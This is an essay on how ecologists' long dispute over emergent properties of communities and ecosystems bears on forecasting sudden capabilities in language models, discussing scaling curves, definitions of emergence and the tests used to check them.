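# Emergent properties in ecology and the forecasting of sudden AI capabilities

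## What it means to call an AI capability emergent

To call a property of a whole emergent is to claim that it does not follow from the parts. Ecologists have long used the term for properties of communities and ecosystems, such as the stability of a food web. In the early 2020s, AI researchers began using it more narrowly, for abilities that small language models lack and that seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. People who want to know what a large system will do usually start by studying its parts or smaller systems of the same kind, because these are easier to study. Calling a property emergent, in either sense, is a warning that this approach may not work.

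### Language models, loss and scaling curves

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. During training, an algorithm gradually changes the parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. Programmers don't enter the facts or the grammar by hand. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, they specify how the network learns and discover afterwards what it can do.

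A model's average error at this guessing is its loss. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually stood at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well a model compresses text. Kaplan adds that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

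Researchers measure particular abilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly 3 × 10²³ for the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. A scaling curve plots performance against training computation, number of parameters or some other measure of size. Scaling curves for loss are very regular. Loss falls as a power of scale, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This pattern holds across more than seven orders of magnitude, but many benchmark curves have very different shapes.

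### The definition of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of the smaller models. On a scaling curve, they wrote, performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then climbs well above random. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this definition the most used in the academic literature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it, with the caution that the suddenness may come from the choice of metric.

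As CSET points out, the definition does not mention suddenness. Wei and colleagues plainly had it in mind, though, since they did not call several record-setting results emergent because the curves behind them were smooth. The claim about prediction does not follow from the definition either. An ability can be absent in small models and present in larger ones and still be foreseeable, if something else that researchers can measure in the small models improves steadily as models grow.

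The standard example, now a historical one, is three-digit addition. The test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, consisted of 2,000 random sums of two numbers below 1,000. The prompt included worked examples, and only exact answers counted as correct. Versions of GPT-3 with up to about 6 billion parameters got around 1% right or less, according to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Memorisation can hardly explain this, because OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 sums and found only 17, and the model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, looked like errors in calculation.

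The evidence for a jump is weaker than the percentages suggest. OpenAI tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a steep but gradual climb would have produced the same two points. Published descriptions also differ on where the jump occurs. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging at 13 billion parameters, but in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, two of the same researchers, Wei and Tay (2022), describe GPT-3's curve for multi-digit addition as flat up to 13 billion. The definition has no rule for whether 8% counts as having the ability, so that is a matter of judgement.

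The threshold has also moved. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had not been specially tuned for arithmetic. The models scored between 98.5% and 100% on three-digit addition. Their sums were easier than OpenAI's because none required carrying, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap from 8%. Wei and colleagues had already warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. They pointed to 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM model beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had not with 175 billion. A threshold of "13 billion parameters" therefore applies to one family of models, trained on particular data in a particular way, and not to addition in general.

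### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a capability emergent may mean that it arrived suddenly, that nobody predicted it, that nobody trained the model for it, or that it belongs to the whole model and to none of its parts. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found AI researchers using the word in the first three senses. They objected that very little of this usage has to do with emergence as complex systems researchers understand it. Any of the four claims can be true of a capability without the others being true, and each needs different evidence.

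Suddenness describes the shape of a curve, so it depends on what the axes measure. A sudden capability rises from near chance to useful within a small step of scale or time, and it can be exactly what the developers trained for. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a small network on a single artificial task in which each output bit depended on three of sixteen input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops, each of which came when the network learned the rule for another output bit. They also examined the Pythia language models, which exist in ten copies at each size, each with different random starting parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, but at a different point in each copy's training. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and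 some small ones never acquired it.

Whether anyone predicts a capability depends partly on what forecasters measure, which method they use and when. A jump can be foreseeable. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that in the GPT-3 family the loss on the correct answer to arithmetic questions improved smoothly with size, and later researchers used a finer metric to reproduce the jump in addition scores. A capability can also surprise people without a jump if nobody has tested for it. Nobody had asked ordinary language models to predict whether people arrested in Florida would reoffend until Ganguli and colleagues did, though they oppose this use. Accuracy rose with size to 63% for their largest model, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an algorithm made for the purpose. The models also reproduced COMPAS's racial bias.

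The claim that nobody trained for an ability is the hardest to check, since it requires knowing what was in the training text. GPT-3's developers tested it on words with scrambled letters or stray punctuation inserted. They thought these puzzles were unlikely to occur in the training text but could not be certain. As far as anyone could tell, the ability to solve them was untrained, yet scores on most of the puzzles grew smoothly with model size, reaching 67% for the stray punctuation and 15% for the harder anagrams. The claim is now weaker for some of the most important capabilities, such as coding, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models directly on code and science problems with the aim of improving those abilities.

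That leaves the oldest meaning, a property of the whole that the parts do not have. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's survey of the subject across the sciences, treats this novelty as the defining feature. For example, a piece of gold has a shine that a single gold atom lacks. McKenzie finds that nobody has shown unpredictability or discontinuity to be necessary or sufficient for emergence. By this standard every ability of a neural network is emergent, because no single parameter can add or translate. CSET accordingly calls emergence the rule in this kind of AI. This is true but of little help to a forecaster, because the definition covers abilities that grew visibly for years as well as those that appeared suddenly.

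Krakauer and colleagues propose a stricter definition. They would call a capability emergent only if the network has reorganised itself internally so that a much simpler description predicts its behaviour without reference to individual parameters, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. They see "no requirement for discontinuity". They also note that a program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last component, and that the resulting jump in performance does not make the improvement emergent. Ecologists' formal definitions depend instead on what an observer could have predicted from the components.

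### Why forecasters of AI risk care

In early 2022, a few months before Wei and colleagues published their definition, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that overall loss improves predictably as developers spend more on training, while specific abilities can appear abruptly. They compare this with weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Suppose that answers to sums make up one token in 100,000 of the text, and that a model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0. The model has gone from hopeless to perfect at sums, but its overall loss has fallen by only 0.00005, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

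A company can justify the cost of a larger model in advance because its loss is predictable, but no one can predict all the specific abilities it will have. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this with harmless abilities. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%, for instance, DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% at every size under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. The researchers worried that a harmful ability could emerge the same way and that safety tests on smaller models would then miss it. CSET gives the example of a model that becomes able, at a certain scale, to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities.

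Since then, loss has become a less reliable guide to a model's general capability. Kaplan still recommends it for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but reinforcement learning now adds a good deal of capability after that stage. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the same company's o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Such limits would protect people only if the measurements track dangerous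 abilities.

"Scale" has also become harder to define, because it now includes the computation a model uses while working on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated cyberattack exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. With a smaller budget, they would have recorded the ability as absent. Comparisons between product releases are even less controlled, because successive products can differ in size, data and training method all at once. Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence that any ability would look sudden on a scaling curve.

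### What ecology offers, and where the comparison fails

Ecologists describe living things at nested levels. An individual is one organism, such as a perch, and all the perch in a lake form a population. The community is all the species living there, from algae to pike, and the ecosystem also includes the water, light and nutrients. A property that makes sense at one level may mean nothing at another. For example, the number of species is a property of a community but not of a single perch. AI has rough counterparts to these levels in the single test item, the training run and the family of models.

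The total weight of the fish in a lake is a collective property, found by weighing each species and adding the results. To claim that the lake has an emergent property, one that goes beyond such sums, an ecologist needs components and a baseline. Components are parts that can be measured separately from the whole, and the baseline is what one would observe if only the known parts and rules were at work. Ecologists have used the word "emergent" for longer than AI researchers have, and they have built experiments around it. They can grow species separately and together, compare the mixture with what they expected from the separate results, and then debate whether that expectation was reasonable. AI researchers have mostly used a different test, comparing large models with small ones.

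The most serious limit to this comparison is that language models are trained. Krakauer and colleagues contrast engineered systems with quartz, which produces electricity under pressure although no design, learning or selection aimed at that result. A language model belongs with the engineered systems, because training adjusts all its parameters towards a target. Ecosystems fall between the two. Natural selection has shaped their organisms, but no comparable process tunes a lake's species towards a chosen level of clarity or fish production. If a lake does something unexpected, interactions among its species and surroundings are an obvious place to look, whereas a model's unexpected behaviour may simply have been learned from its training text.

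A lake is also one object that changes over time, whereas each point on a scaling curve is a separate model. The GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters is not a later stage of the one with 13 billion, so a single training run is a closer parallel to a lake's history. An ecologist can often vary one thing, such as the amount of phosphorus entering the water, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that "scale", the curve's horizontal axis, bundles together a vast number of interdependent parameters and pieces of text. An ecologist can also count the species in a lake, while researchers have no agreed list of a language model's parts. Candidates include individual parameters, groups of parameters that work together, and skills such as carrying a one.

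## How ecologists came to disagree about wholes and parts

From 1916 until about 1980, ecologists argued over whether a plant community, such as a forest or a meadow, is a real unit with properties of its own or only a name for the plants that happen to grow in one place. They generally used "emergent property" to mean a property of the whole that nobody could predict by studying the parts.

### Clements and the community as an organism

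When a farmer abandons a field or a glacier retreats, plants colonise the ground in stages. Weeds may come first, then shrubs and finally trees. Ecologists call this process succession. In *Plant succession*, the American botanist Frederic Clements (1916) theorised that the plant community is an organism that develops through these stages. He considered the last stage, the climax, to be the adult form and compared the earlier stages to larvae. In his theory, climate determines the climax, so each climatic region has only one.

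Taken literally, the theory has consequences that a botanist can check, and Arthur Tansley examined several of them in *The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts and Terms* (1935). Tansley, who worked at Oxford, considered Clements the greatest creator of the modern science of vegetation but had never accepted this part of the theory. One consequence is that succession should never run backwards, because an organism matures in one direction. Every site in a region should also end up with the same vegetation, whatever its soil. And the species of a community should stay together when the climate changes. Clements thought that an advancing ice sheet would push whole zones of vegetation across a continent "as if they were strung on a string".

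Botanists knew of apparent exceptions. Grazing animals can gradually turn forest into grassland, and in parts of Europe rain seemed to have washed enough out of the soil to turn forest into heath. Waterlogged or very acid soils have their own vegetation, which shows no sign of becoming the regional climax. Clements doubted the heath example, and Tansley agreed that strict proof would take long observation and controlled experiments.

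Clements and his follower John Phillips dealt with many such cases by reclassifying them. They might call vegetation that differed from the climax a stage that the soil had delayed, perhaps for a very long time, or a local variation of the climax. Clements also used the terms "subclimax" and "proclimax" for stable vegetation that fell short of the climax. With these categories, hardly any observation could count against the theory of a single climax. Tansley suspected Phillips of making the facts fit the theory.

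The comparison with an organism had other problems. The same kind of forest can develop from open water or bare rock, but no animal can begin life in two opposite ways. Tansley still thought a mature community was organised enough to be called a "quasi-organism", because its members adjust to one another and to their habitat.

### Gleason's individual species

Nine years before Tansley's article, Henry Gleason had offered a much simpler explanation in *The Individualistic Concept of the Plant Association* (1926). He suggested that an association, a type of plant community such as beech and maple forest, was "merely a coincidence". Plants scatter their seeds over the surrounding land, and a seed grows where the light, moisture, soil and warmth suit it, so species with similar needs end up together. The same mixture recurs across a region because the same conditions recur and the same species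 supply the seeds.

One of Gleason's examples was the forest on the floodplain of the Mississippi. In southeastern Minnesota, each mile looks like the next. Further downstream, new species gradually appear and old ones drop out. After several hundred miles almost all the plants are different, yet a botanist could not sensibly draw a boundary anywhere along the way. Gleason also imagined a set of identical ponds in farmland. Cattails colonise one, bulrushes another and irises a third, only because wind and birds happened to bring different seeds.

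Gleason held that a plant responds to its conditions, whatever produces them, and does not otherwise respond to the community around it. He accepted that plants alter the light and soil for one another and that some species need a particular host. Later ecologists often took him to mean that communities are random collections of plants, a misreading that *H.A. Gleason and the Individualistic Hypothesis Revisited* (2002) tries to correct.

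Gleason's theory is harder to refute than it looks because he expected sharp edges between communities wherever the environment or the supply of seeds changes abruptly. A sharp edge therefore does not refute it by itself. Stronger evidence against him would be many species starting and stopping at the same places along a slope where conditions change evenly and seeds travel freely.

Gleason had little evidence of this kind either way. The ponds were a thought experiment, and the account of the Mississippi gives no counts of plants. Gleason did mention quantitative work from 1911 to 1923, which found that plants were distributed within communities much as chance would predict. That was an early comparison with a baseline, but it does not show what happens where two communities meet. Gleason's argument persuaded few people at first. According to the historian Malcolm Nicolson's *Robert Harding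 Whittaker and the Individualistic Hypothesis* (2016), Gleason was the only American botanist to dissent from the prevailing view between 1917 and 1944.

### Phillips, Tansley and the ecosystem

Phillips, an ecologist working in South Africa, moved the argument towards philosophy in three articles of 1934 and 1935. He drew on emergent evolution, the doctrine that new and unpredictable qualities appear as matter becomes more organised, and on holism, the South African statesman Jan Smuts's idea that nature tends to form wholes. Phillips claimed that a community's effect on its habitat differs from the sum of the effects its members would have if they lived apart. He also regarded the whole as a cause in its own right.

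Tansley asked what this sum could be. Organisms always live under some conditions, and Phillips had not specified the conditions under which to consider them separately, so there was nothing to compare the community with. Tansley also distinguished between what nobody can predict yet and what nobody could ever predict. He argued that the properties of water may be unpredictable with present knowledge, but surely not for someone who fully understood hydrogen, oxygen and the forces between them. He was willing to call a community the cause of its own activities, in a sense, but he still saw these activities as only the combined actions of its members, each modified by the others.

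Tansley proposed the ecosystem in place of the organism. An ecosystem is a single physical system made up of the organisms, the climate, the soil and everything else that affects them. He conceded that researchers partly create such systems by choosing their boundaries, since real systems overlap. Vallino and Rastetter (2015), in *Ecosystem's 80th and the Reemergence of Emergence*, describe the new word as largely a rejection of emergence as Phillips understood it. They add that Tansley, as editor of the *Journal of Ecology*, printed Phillips's article with a footnote that they read as a disclaimer. But Tansley called emergent evolution "perfectly sound" when stated in a particular way, and agreed that interaction produces new entities.

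Tansley's objection to the idea of a sum of the parts succeeded against Phillips, but it does not rule out experiments that compare species grown separately and together. Once a researcher has fixed the conditions, the claim that the mixture differs from the sum of its parts has a definite meaning and may turn out to be false.

### Whittaker's test in the Smoky Mountains

The best-known test of the two theories began as a study of insects. Robert Whittaker wanted to do graduate work in botany at the University of Illinois, but the department turned him down for lack of background, according to the National Academies' *Robert H. Whittaker*. He joined the zoology department instead and set out to study foliage insects in the Great Smoky Mountains of Tennessee. According to Nicolson, his preliminary survey of the vegetation grew into the whole thesis, which he finished in 1948 and published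 in revised form in 1956. His supervisors favoured a view close to Clements's. Whittaker expected to find species grouped together, according to the National Park Service.

The two theories make different predictions about where species' ranges begin and end. Suppose a botanist draws a curve for each species, showing its abundance from the moist valley bottom to the dry ridge. If communities are real units, the curves should fall into groups. Species in the same group should start and stop together, roughly where the next group starts, so that range limits cluster at a few points. If each species follows its own requirements, the limits should be scattered and the vegetation should change gradually all the way up. Shipley and Keddy (1987) later turned these predictions into statistical hypotheses, specifying a gradient that changes at a constant rate. Without this condition the test would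 be unfair, because even Gleason expected vegetation to change suddenly where conditions do.

Botanists of the time usually sampled good examples of communities they already recognised. Whittaker chose sites without first deciding which communities existed, though Nicolson doubts that the choice was random in the statistical sense. He laid out six lines of sites from valley to ridge and usually recorded about 100 tree stems at each. The abundance of each species rose and fell gradually, with peaks in different places, and he found no groups of species that shared the same limits. Whittaker concluded that Gleason was right and that ecologists must abandon the association as a fundamental unit.

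Rexford Daubenmire, a leading defender of community units, objected that Whittaker had included too many disturbed and intermediate stands. This was a serious objection, because oversampling the transitions would make narrow boundaries look wide. But the two theories differed over these transitions, so a botanist who left them out would find distinct communities whether or not they existed.

A more damaging criticism came much later. Wilson, Agnew and Sykes (2004), in *Ecology or mythology*, went back to Whittaker's methods and found that he had never measured moisture. He had used the trees instead. By looking at where each species grew along the slopes, he sorted the species into four classes, from 0 for the moistest sites to 3 for the driest. The moisture score of a site was the average class of its trees,

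$$m_j = \frac{\sum_i n_{ij}\,s_i}{\sum_i n_{ij}}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of stems of species $i$ at site $j$ and $s_i$ is the class of that species. A site with 60 stems of class 0 and 40 of class 3 would score 1.2, whatever its soil was like. Whittaker then plotted the abundance of each species against a scale that he had built from the same abundances.

Wilson and colleagues call this circular. They also found smooth curves drawn through widely scattered points. For instance, Whittaker drew a neat bell-shaped curve for the hemlock *Tsuga canadensis* that the data barely support. Textbooks reproduced curves like this for decades, and several presented them as actual distributions. Whittaker also studied the effect of altitude, which he could measure directly, but the subjective choice of sites affects those results too.

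Wilson and colleagues still think Whittaker's main conclusions may be correct, and other evidence supports them. John Curtis and Robert McIntosh studied the hardwood forests of southwestern Wisconsin, and Wilson and colleagues consider their analysis more careful than Whittaker's. According to Nicolson, Curtis and McIntosh told a meeting in 1950 that they had found a continuous progression of stands and no discernible types.

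The result does not hold everywhere. Shipley and Keddy tested both theories along a gradient of water depth in a freshwater marsh in Quebec, and neither fitted. The limits of species' ranges clustered at certain depths, which contradicts the individualistic hypothesis as they stated it. If whole communities replace one another, the upper and lower limits should cluster at the same depths, but they did not consistently do so. Both results were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

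Gleason's own theory may survive this test, since it doesn't rule out several species sharing the same physical limit. Translating a verbal theory into a statistical one involves choices, and a different translation could have passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ecology* treats this as a general problem in the field. Ecologists can turn the same informal hypothesis into very different formal ones, and if one fails, they may reject the original idea too quickly.

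Whittaker's study and the marsh study tested whether communities are separate units, not whether they have emergent properties. A forest can change gradually from valley to ridge even if its trees strongly affect one another, and Wilson and colleagues point out that Whittaker's curves do not rule out such effects. For the same reason, a smooth scaling curve is not evidence that a language model's skills develop independently.

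### Energy flow and the return of emergence

While plant ecologists were giving up the idea of the community as an organism, the brothers Eugene and Howard Odum revived the idea of emergence at the level of the ecosystem. By 1971 Eugene Odum was teaching in his textbook *Fundamentals of Ecology* that findings at one level help ecologists study another but never completely explain it. In their research the Odums traced energy through ecosystems. Plants capture sunlight, animals eat the plants and each other, and some of the energy escapes as heat at each step. Howard Odum developed circuit diagrams for these flows and applied them to systems of all sizes, up to the whole living world.

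Measuring a whole directly does not show that it has emergent properties. At Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, for example, the Odums estimated the production of an entire coral reef community from changes in the oxygen content of the water flowing across it. But the reef's production might be just the sum of what each species produces, like the total weight of the fish in a lake.

Eugene Odum treated energy flow as an emergent property in 1977. The philosopher Donato Bergandi (2000), in *Eco-cybernetics*, objects that it is only a collective property, a distinction the ecologist George Salt had drawn in 1979. Bergandi argues that the Odums professed holism but in practice translated every property of an ecosystem into energy, and every form of energy into heat, an approach he calls "hyper-reductionist". *The Classical Holism-Reductionism Debate in Ecology* helps to explain how one method could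 seem both holistic and reductionist. Energy accounting treats the system as a whole, but it also reduces everything about that system to physics.

Bergandi criticizes the label more than the research, and he accepts that the method is legitimate for some purposes. He proposes studying each level together with the levels above and below it, as hierarchy theorists also encourage. An ecologist who follows this advice still needs a way to decide which result would show that a property is emergent.

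In the 1980 essay *A Succession of Paradigms in Ecology*, the ecologist Daniel Simberloff compared Clements's climax to the ideal types of biologists before Darwin, who dismissed real variation as noise. Simberloff wanted ecologists to study populations and take chance seriously, and saw the idea of the self-regulating ecosystem as a remnant of that older thinking. The biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin replied the same year in *Dialectics and Reductionism in Ecology*. They also rejected Clements's ideal types, but thought Simberloff had confused materialism with reductionism. In their view, a community is a real but changeable whole, and the whole and its parts shape each other.

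A simple model of algae and the animals that graze on them shows the kind of dependence they had in mind. If $A$ is the amount of algae and $H$ the number of grazers, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A(r - aH), \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = H(eaA - m)$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of ungrazed algae, $a$ the rate of grazing, $e$ the efficiency with which grazers turn food into offspring, and $m$ their death rate. The two populations balance when $A = m/(ea)$ and $H = r/a$. Fertiliser raises $r$, so the populations balance with more grazers but the same amount of algae. Someone who had studied only the algae would have expected more algae. Still, the result follows from the equations, so it is not unpredictable in the sense Phillips wanted.

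Levins and Lewontin could have accepted all of this, and so could Simberloff. Simberloff disagreed with them about whether the community is a thing in its own right, and counting algae or grazers would not settle that question.

### Which disagreements the evidence could settle

According to *The Classical Holism-Reductionism Debate in Ecology*, the dispute between those who see communities as organisms and those who see only individuals "cannot be resolved empirically", because the two sides start from different broad views of the world. This seems right for the argument over what a community is, but too sweeping for the whole history, because opinion did change on where species' ranges begin and end. In a 1955 letter quoted by Nicolson, Curtis told Gleason that the great majority of investigators were rapidly coming round to Gleason's hypothesis. Whittaker struggled for years with the journal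 editor Henry Oosting to get his work published, but Oosting later used Whittaker's methods himself.

Whittaker's evidence was poorer than his readers realised, but he had described a pattern that others could look for. They could repeat the work in Wisconsin or Quebec, find fault with the sampling and get a different answer. The arguments over holism produced no pattern that could be checked this way. Phillips never said which separate measurements should go into his sum, and Eugene Odum called a quantity "emergent" without comparing it with any prediction from the species.

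Ecologists kept using the word "emergence" in different ways. Vallino and Rastetter distinguish at least three concepts, and suspect that people often use the term just to express surprise at something complicated. In teleological emergence, the idea Tansley opposed, the interactions of the parts cannot explain a property of the whole. In chaotic emergence, the interactions can explain the property, but the outcome is very sensitive to the starting conditions. They consider the third concept, mechanistic emergence, closer to common usage.

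A failed prediction can never establish teleological emergence, because a sceptic can always reply, as Tansley did about water, that nobody yet knows enough about the parts. Chaos is easier to check, at least in a model, because a researcher can run the model twice from almost identical starting values and see whether the results diverge.

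## Defining emergence as what the components do not predict

In 1979 the ecologist George Salt proposed a definition of emergence that did not require deciding whether a community is a real thing. He defined an emergent property of an ecological unit (a population, community or ecosystem) as one that is "wholly unpredictable from observation of the components of that unit". Anand and Li (2002) quote this definition in full and accept it in defending their own research on vegetation. Salt added the corollary that an ecologist can discern an emergent property only by observing the unit itself.

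### Energy flow under Salt's definition

Salt contrasted emergent properties with collective ones, which follow from the statistics of the level below. Eugene Odum had a similar idea of emergence. According to *Does It Matter Whether Ecosystems Are Real?*, he took it to mean that a thing's properties can't be predicted from its components. Bergandi nevertheless used Salt's contrast to reject Odum's claim that energy flow is emergent.

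Bergandi made the same complaint about the landscape ecologists Zev Naveh and Arthur Lieberman, who had listed productivity and biodiversity as emergent properties of a landscape. In Bergandi's view, researchers get both figures by analysing the parts and adding up the results.

This is a fair criticism of the label, but it passes over a difficulty. Suppose that two shrubs each capture 10 units of sunlight a day when they grow alone, and only 8 when they grow side by side, because each shades the other. The pair captures 16 units. An ecologist who measures each shrub in place gets 8 + 8 = 16 and calls the total collective. Another, who measured the shrubs alone, expected 20. In general, if $e_i$ is the energy that organism $i$ captures, then

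$$E_{\text{whole}} = \sum_i e_i^{\text{in place}}, \qquad \text{but often} \qquad E_{\text{whole}} \neq \sum_i e_i^{\text{alone}}$$

The equation on the left is an accounting identity that holds for any total, while the sum on the right is a prediction that can be wrong. Odum could have defended the word "emergent" by measuring the organisms separately and showing that the sum did not predict the total.

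Even then, the word "wholly" in Salt's definition would have been a problem. A forecast of 20 when the answer is 16 is poor but far better than none, so the sunlight captured by the shrubs is not wholly unpredictable. Taken literally, the definition excludes nearly every interaction that ecologists study. In practice, they have read it more loosely and called a property emergent when the obvious prediction from the parts fails.

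### Unpredictable to whom, and from which observations

Salt's definition does not specify who is predicting or what that person knows. A botanist who attacked Anand and Li's work used a cat to show why this matters. Someone who has only seen a cat asleep might take it for a kind of cushion, and could not predict that a steak behind a closed door would disappear once somebody opened the door. Anyone who has kept a cat could predict this, so to them it is not emergent. The critic concluded that properties are emergent only to the extent that people are ignorant of the components.

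Anand and Li replied by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance. Mistaking a cat for a cushion is imprecise observation, which they agreed produces no interesting emergence. Overlooking the person who opens the door is a failure to consider a higher level of the system, which they thought more important. They also argued that no one can reliably predict how chaotic and self-organising systems behave as a whole, however much they know about how the parts interact.

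The argument from the door is weak, because an observer who notices the person has one more component to study. The argument from chaos is better but too sweeping. Grimm and Railsback (2005), in *Individual-based Modeling and Ecology*, describe laboratory populations of young fish in which tiny differences in starting size led to completely different distributions of final size. Fish that started slightly larger competed better and could eat the others. A computer model that followed the fish predicted these outcomes accurately. The final sizes could therefore be predicted from the model and exact starting measurements, but not from a rough idea of the starting sizes.

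Anand and Li's own example shows how easily an observer can miss an available prediction. They counted plants in a row of adjoining plots, then merged the plots into larger and larger blocks. The variance of the counts rose with block size, following a straight line on logarithmic axes. They called this power law an emergent property of the vegetation. Their critic also got a straight line by scattering imaginary plants at random along a simulated row of plots.

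The reason is simple. If plants land at random, without affecting one another, the number in a plot follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A block of $k$ plots with an average of $\lambda$ plants each then has

$$\operatorname{Var}(k) = k\lambda, \qquad \log \operatorname{Var}(k) = \log \lambda + \log k$$

This is a straight line with a slope of 1. It follows from the average number of plants and the laws of chance, so the line alone is no evidence that the vegetation is organised. A slope clearly different from 1 would need explaining, though patchy soil might explain it. Anand and Li conceded that their result might be a mathematical artefact and that they had not found its mechanism. They maintained that it might also be emergent, mainly because complex systems often have emergent properties, which is a reason to look for emergence but doesn't show that they found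 it.

Salt's definition is also unclear about what counts as observing the components. Anand and Li cite research on forests, which produce less wood as they age. The researchers called this decline emergent because it has more to do with changes in how the trees stand together and how their crowns share the light than with old trees growing slowly. A forester who had studied only single trees in the open would not have predicted the decline, but might have after also measuring how trees of different heights shade their neighbours.

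If ecologists may base their predictions only on observations of isolated organisms, almost everything in a community is emergent, because organisms nearly always affect each other, but if they may use everything the organisms do in the community, nothing is emergent. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the founder of general system theory, came close to this second position. According to Bergandi, he held that anyone who knows all the parts of a system and the relations between them can derive its behaviour. Bergandi objects that this leaves nothing of the problem of emergence. The objection is right, and the only remedy is to specify in advance which observations the prediction may use.

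### Broad's version and the shrinking list of examples

Philosophers had tried to do this long before Salt. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill distinguished effects that add up, as two pushes on a cart do, from effects that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* illustrates the second kind with the reaction of sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid, which produces sodium chloride and water. This result is in no sense the sum of what the acid and the base do separately. The British emergentists built on Mill's idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they believed that everything consists of matter, but that matter acquires new properties as it becomes more organised.

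The most careful definition of this kind comes from *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. When components in a certain relation make up a whole, Broad called a property of that whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of the components in isolation and in other wholes. In one of his examples, common salt, he thought that, as far as anyone then knew, a chemist could study sodium, chlorine, sodium sulphate and silver chloride forever without being able to deduce how sodium chloride behaves.

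Broad's definition deals with two of the gaps in Salt's. It assumes a predictor who knows everything about the components, so a surprise caused by ignorance does not count as emergence. It also lets the predictor use observations of the components alone and in every combination except the one in question. An ecologist applying this to three species could use results from each species and each pair, but not from all three together.

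Quantum mechanics soon explained chemical bonds, and the biochemistry of DNA later did much the same for inheritance. In *Emergence: logical, functional and dynamical*, the philosopher Sandra Mitchell (2012) writes that these explanations meant the standard examples of emergence no longer counted as emergent, and that scientists then hardly used the word for decades. Under Salt's definition, the properties of table salt were emergent in 1900 and later stopped being emergent because knowledge had changed, while under Broad's they had never been emergent and people had been wrong to think they were.

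Broad's definition has the apparent advantage of not changing with the state of science, but it shares the weakness of teleological emergence. No failed prediction can establish that a property is emergent, because no one has complete knowledge of a perch, let alone a lake. Some modern definitions go to the other extreme. A glossary of ecotoxicology gives the definition from IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical terms, in which *emergent properties* are those that nobody can predict "solely from our limited understanding of the system's parts". By this definition, any new discovery about the parts can shorten the list of emergent properties.

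Decision-makers can accept this dependence on knowledge as long as it is explicit. According to Bergandi, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby thought that full knowledge of the parts should in principle allow a complete prediction, but that people often lack it and must then treat the system as an unanalysed whole. A usable claim of emergence would therefore state the theory, the measurements and the date. Other ecologists can check the claim "In 2026, nobody could predict this from measurements of each species alone using the standard competition equations", but they cannot check "This is emergent" without those details.

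### Emergent or imposed

Computers changed what ecologists meant by "emergent". In an individual-based model, the programmer writes rules for single organisms, such as when a fish feeds or a tree dies, and the computer simulates thousands of those organisms over time. Everything the population does follows from those rules. By Salt's definition, nothing in such a model could be emergent for anyone able to run it, yet modellers use the word routinely.

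*Emergent Global Patterns of Ecosystem Structure and Function* (Harfoot, Newbold and colleagues, 2014) describes the Madingley Model, which derives ecosystems from individuals. The model covers the land and the upper ocean, except near the poles. It sorts animals into 19 groups by traits such as diet and whether they are warm-blooded, rather than into species, and gives them rules for eating, metabolism, growth, reproduction, movement and death. The programmers set no targets for the structure of the food web or the lifespans of the animals, and the model produces both. Harfoot and colleagues call a pattern emergent because the model derives it from the individuals, which Salt would have considered a reason to deny that it is emergent.

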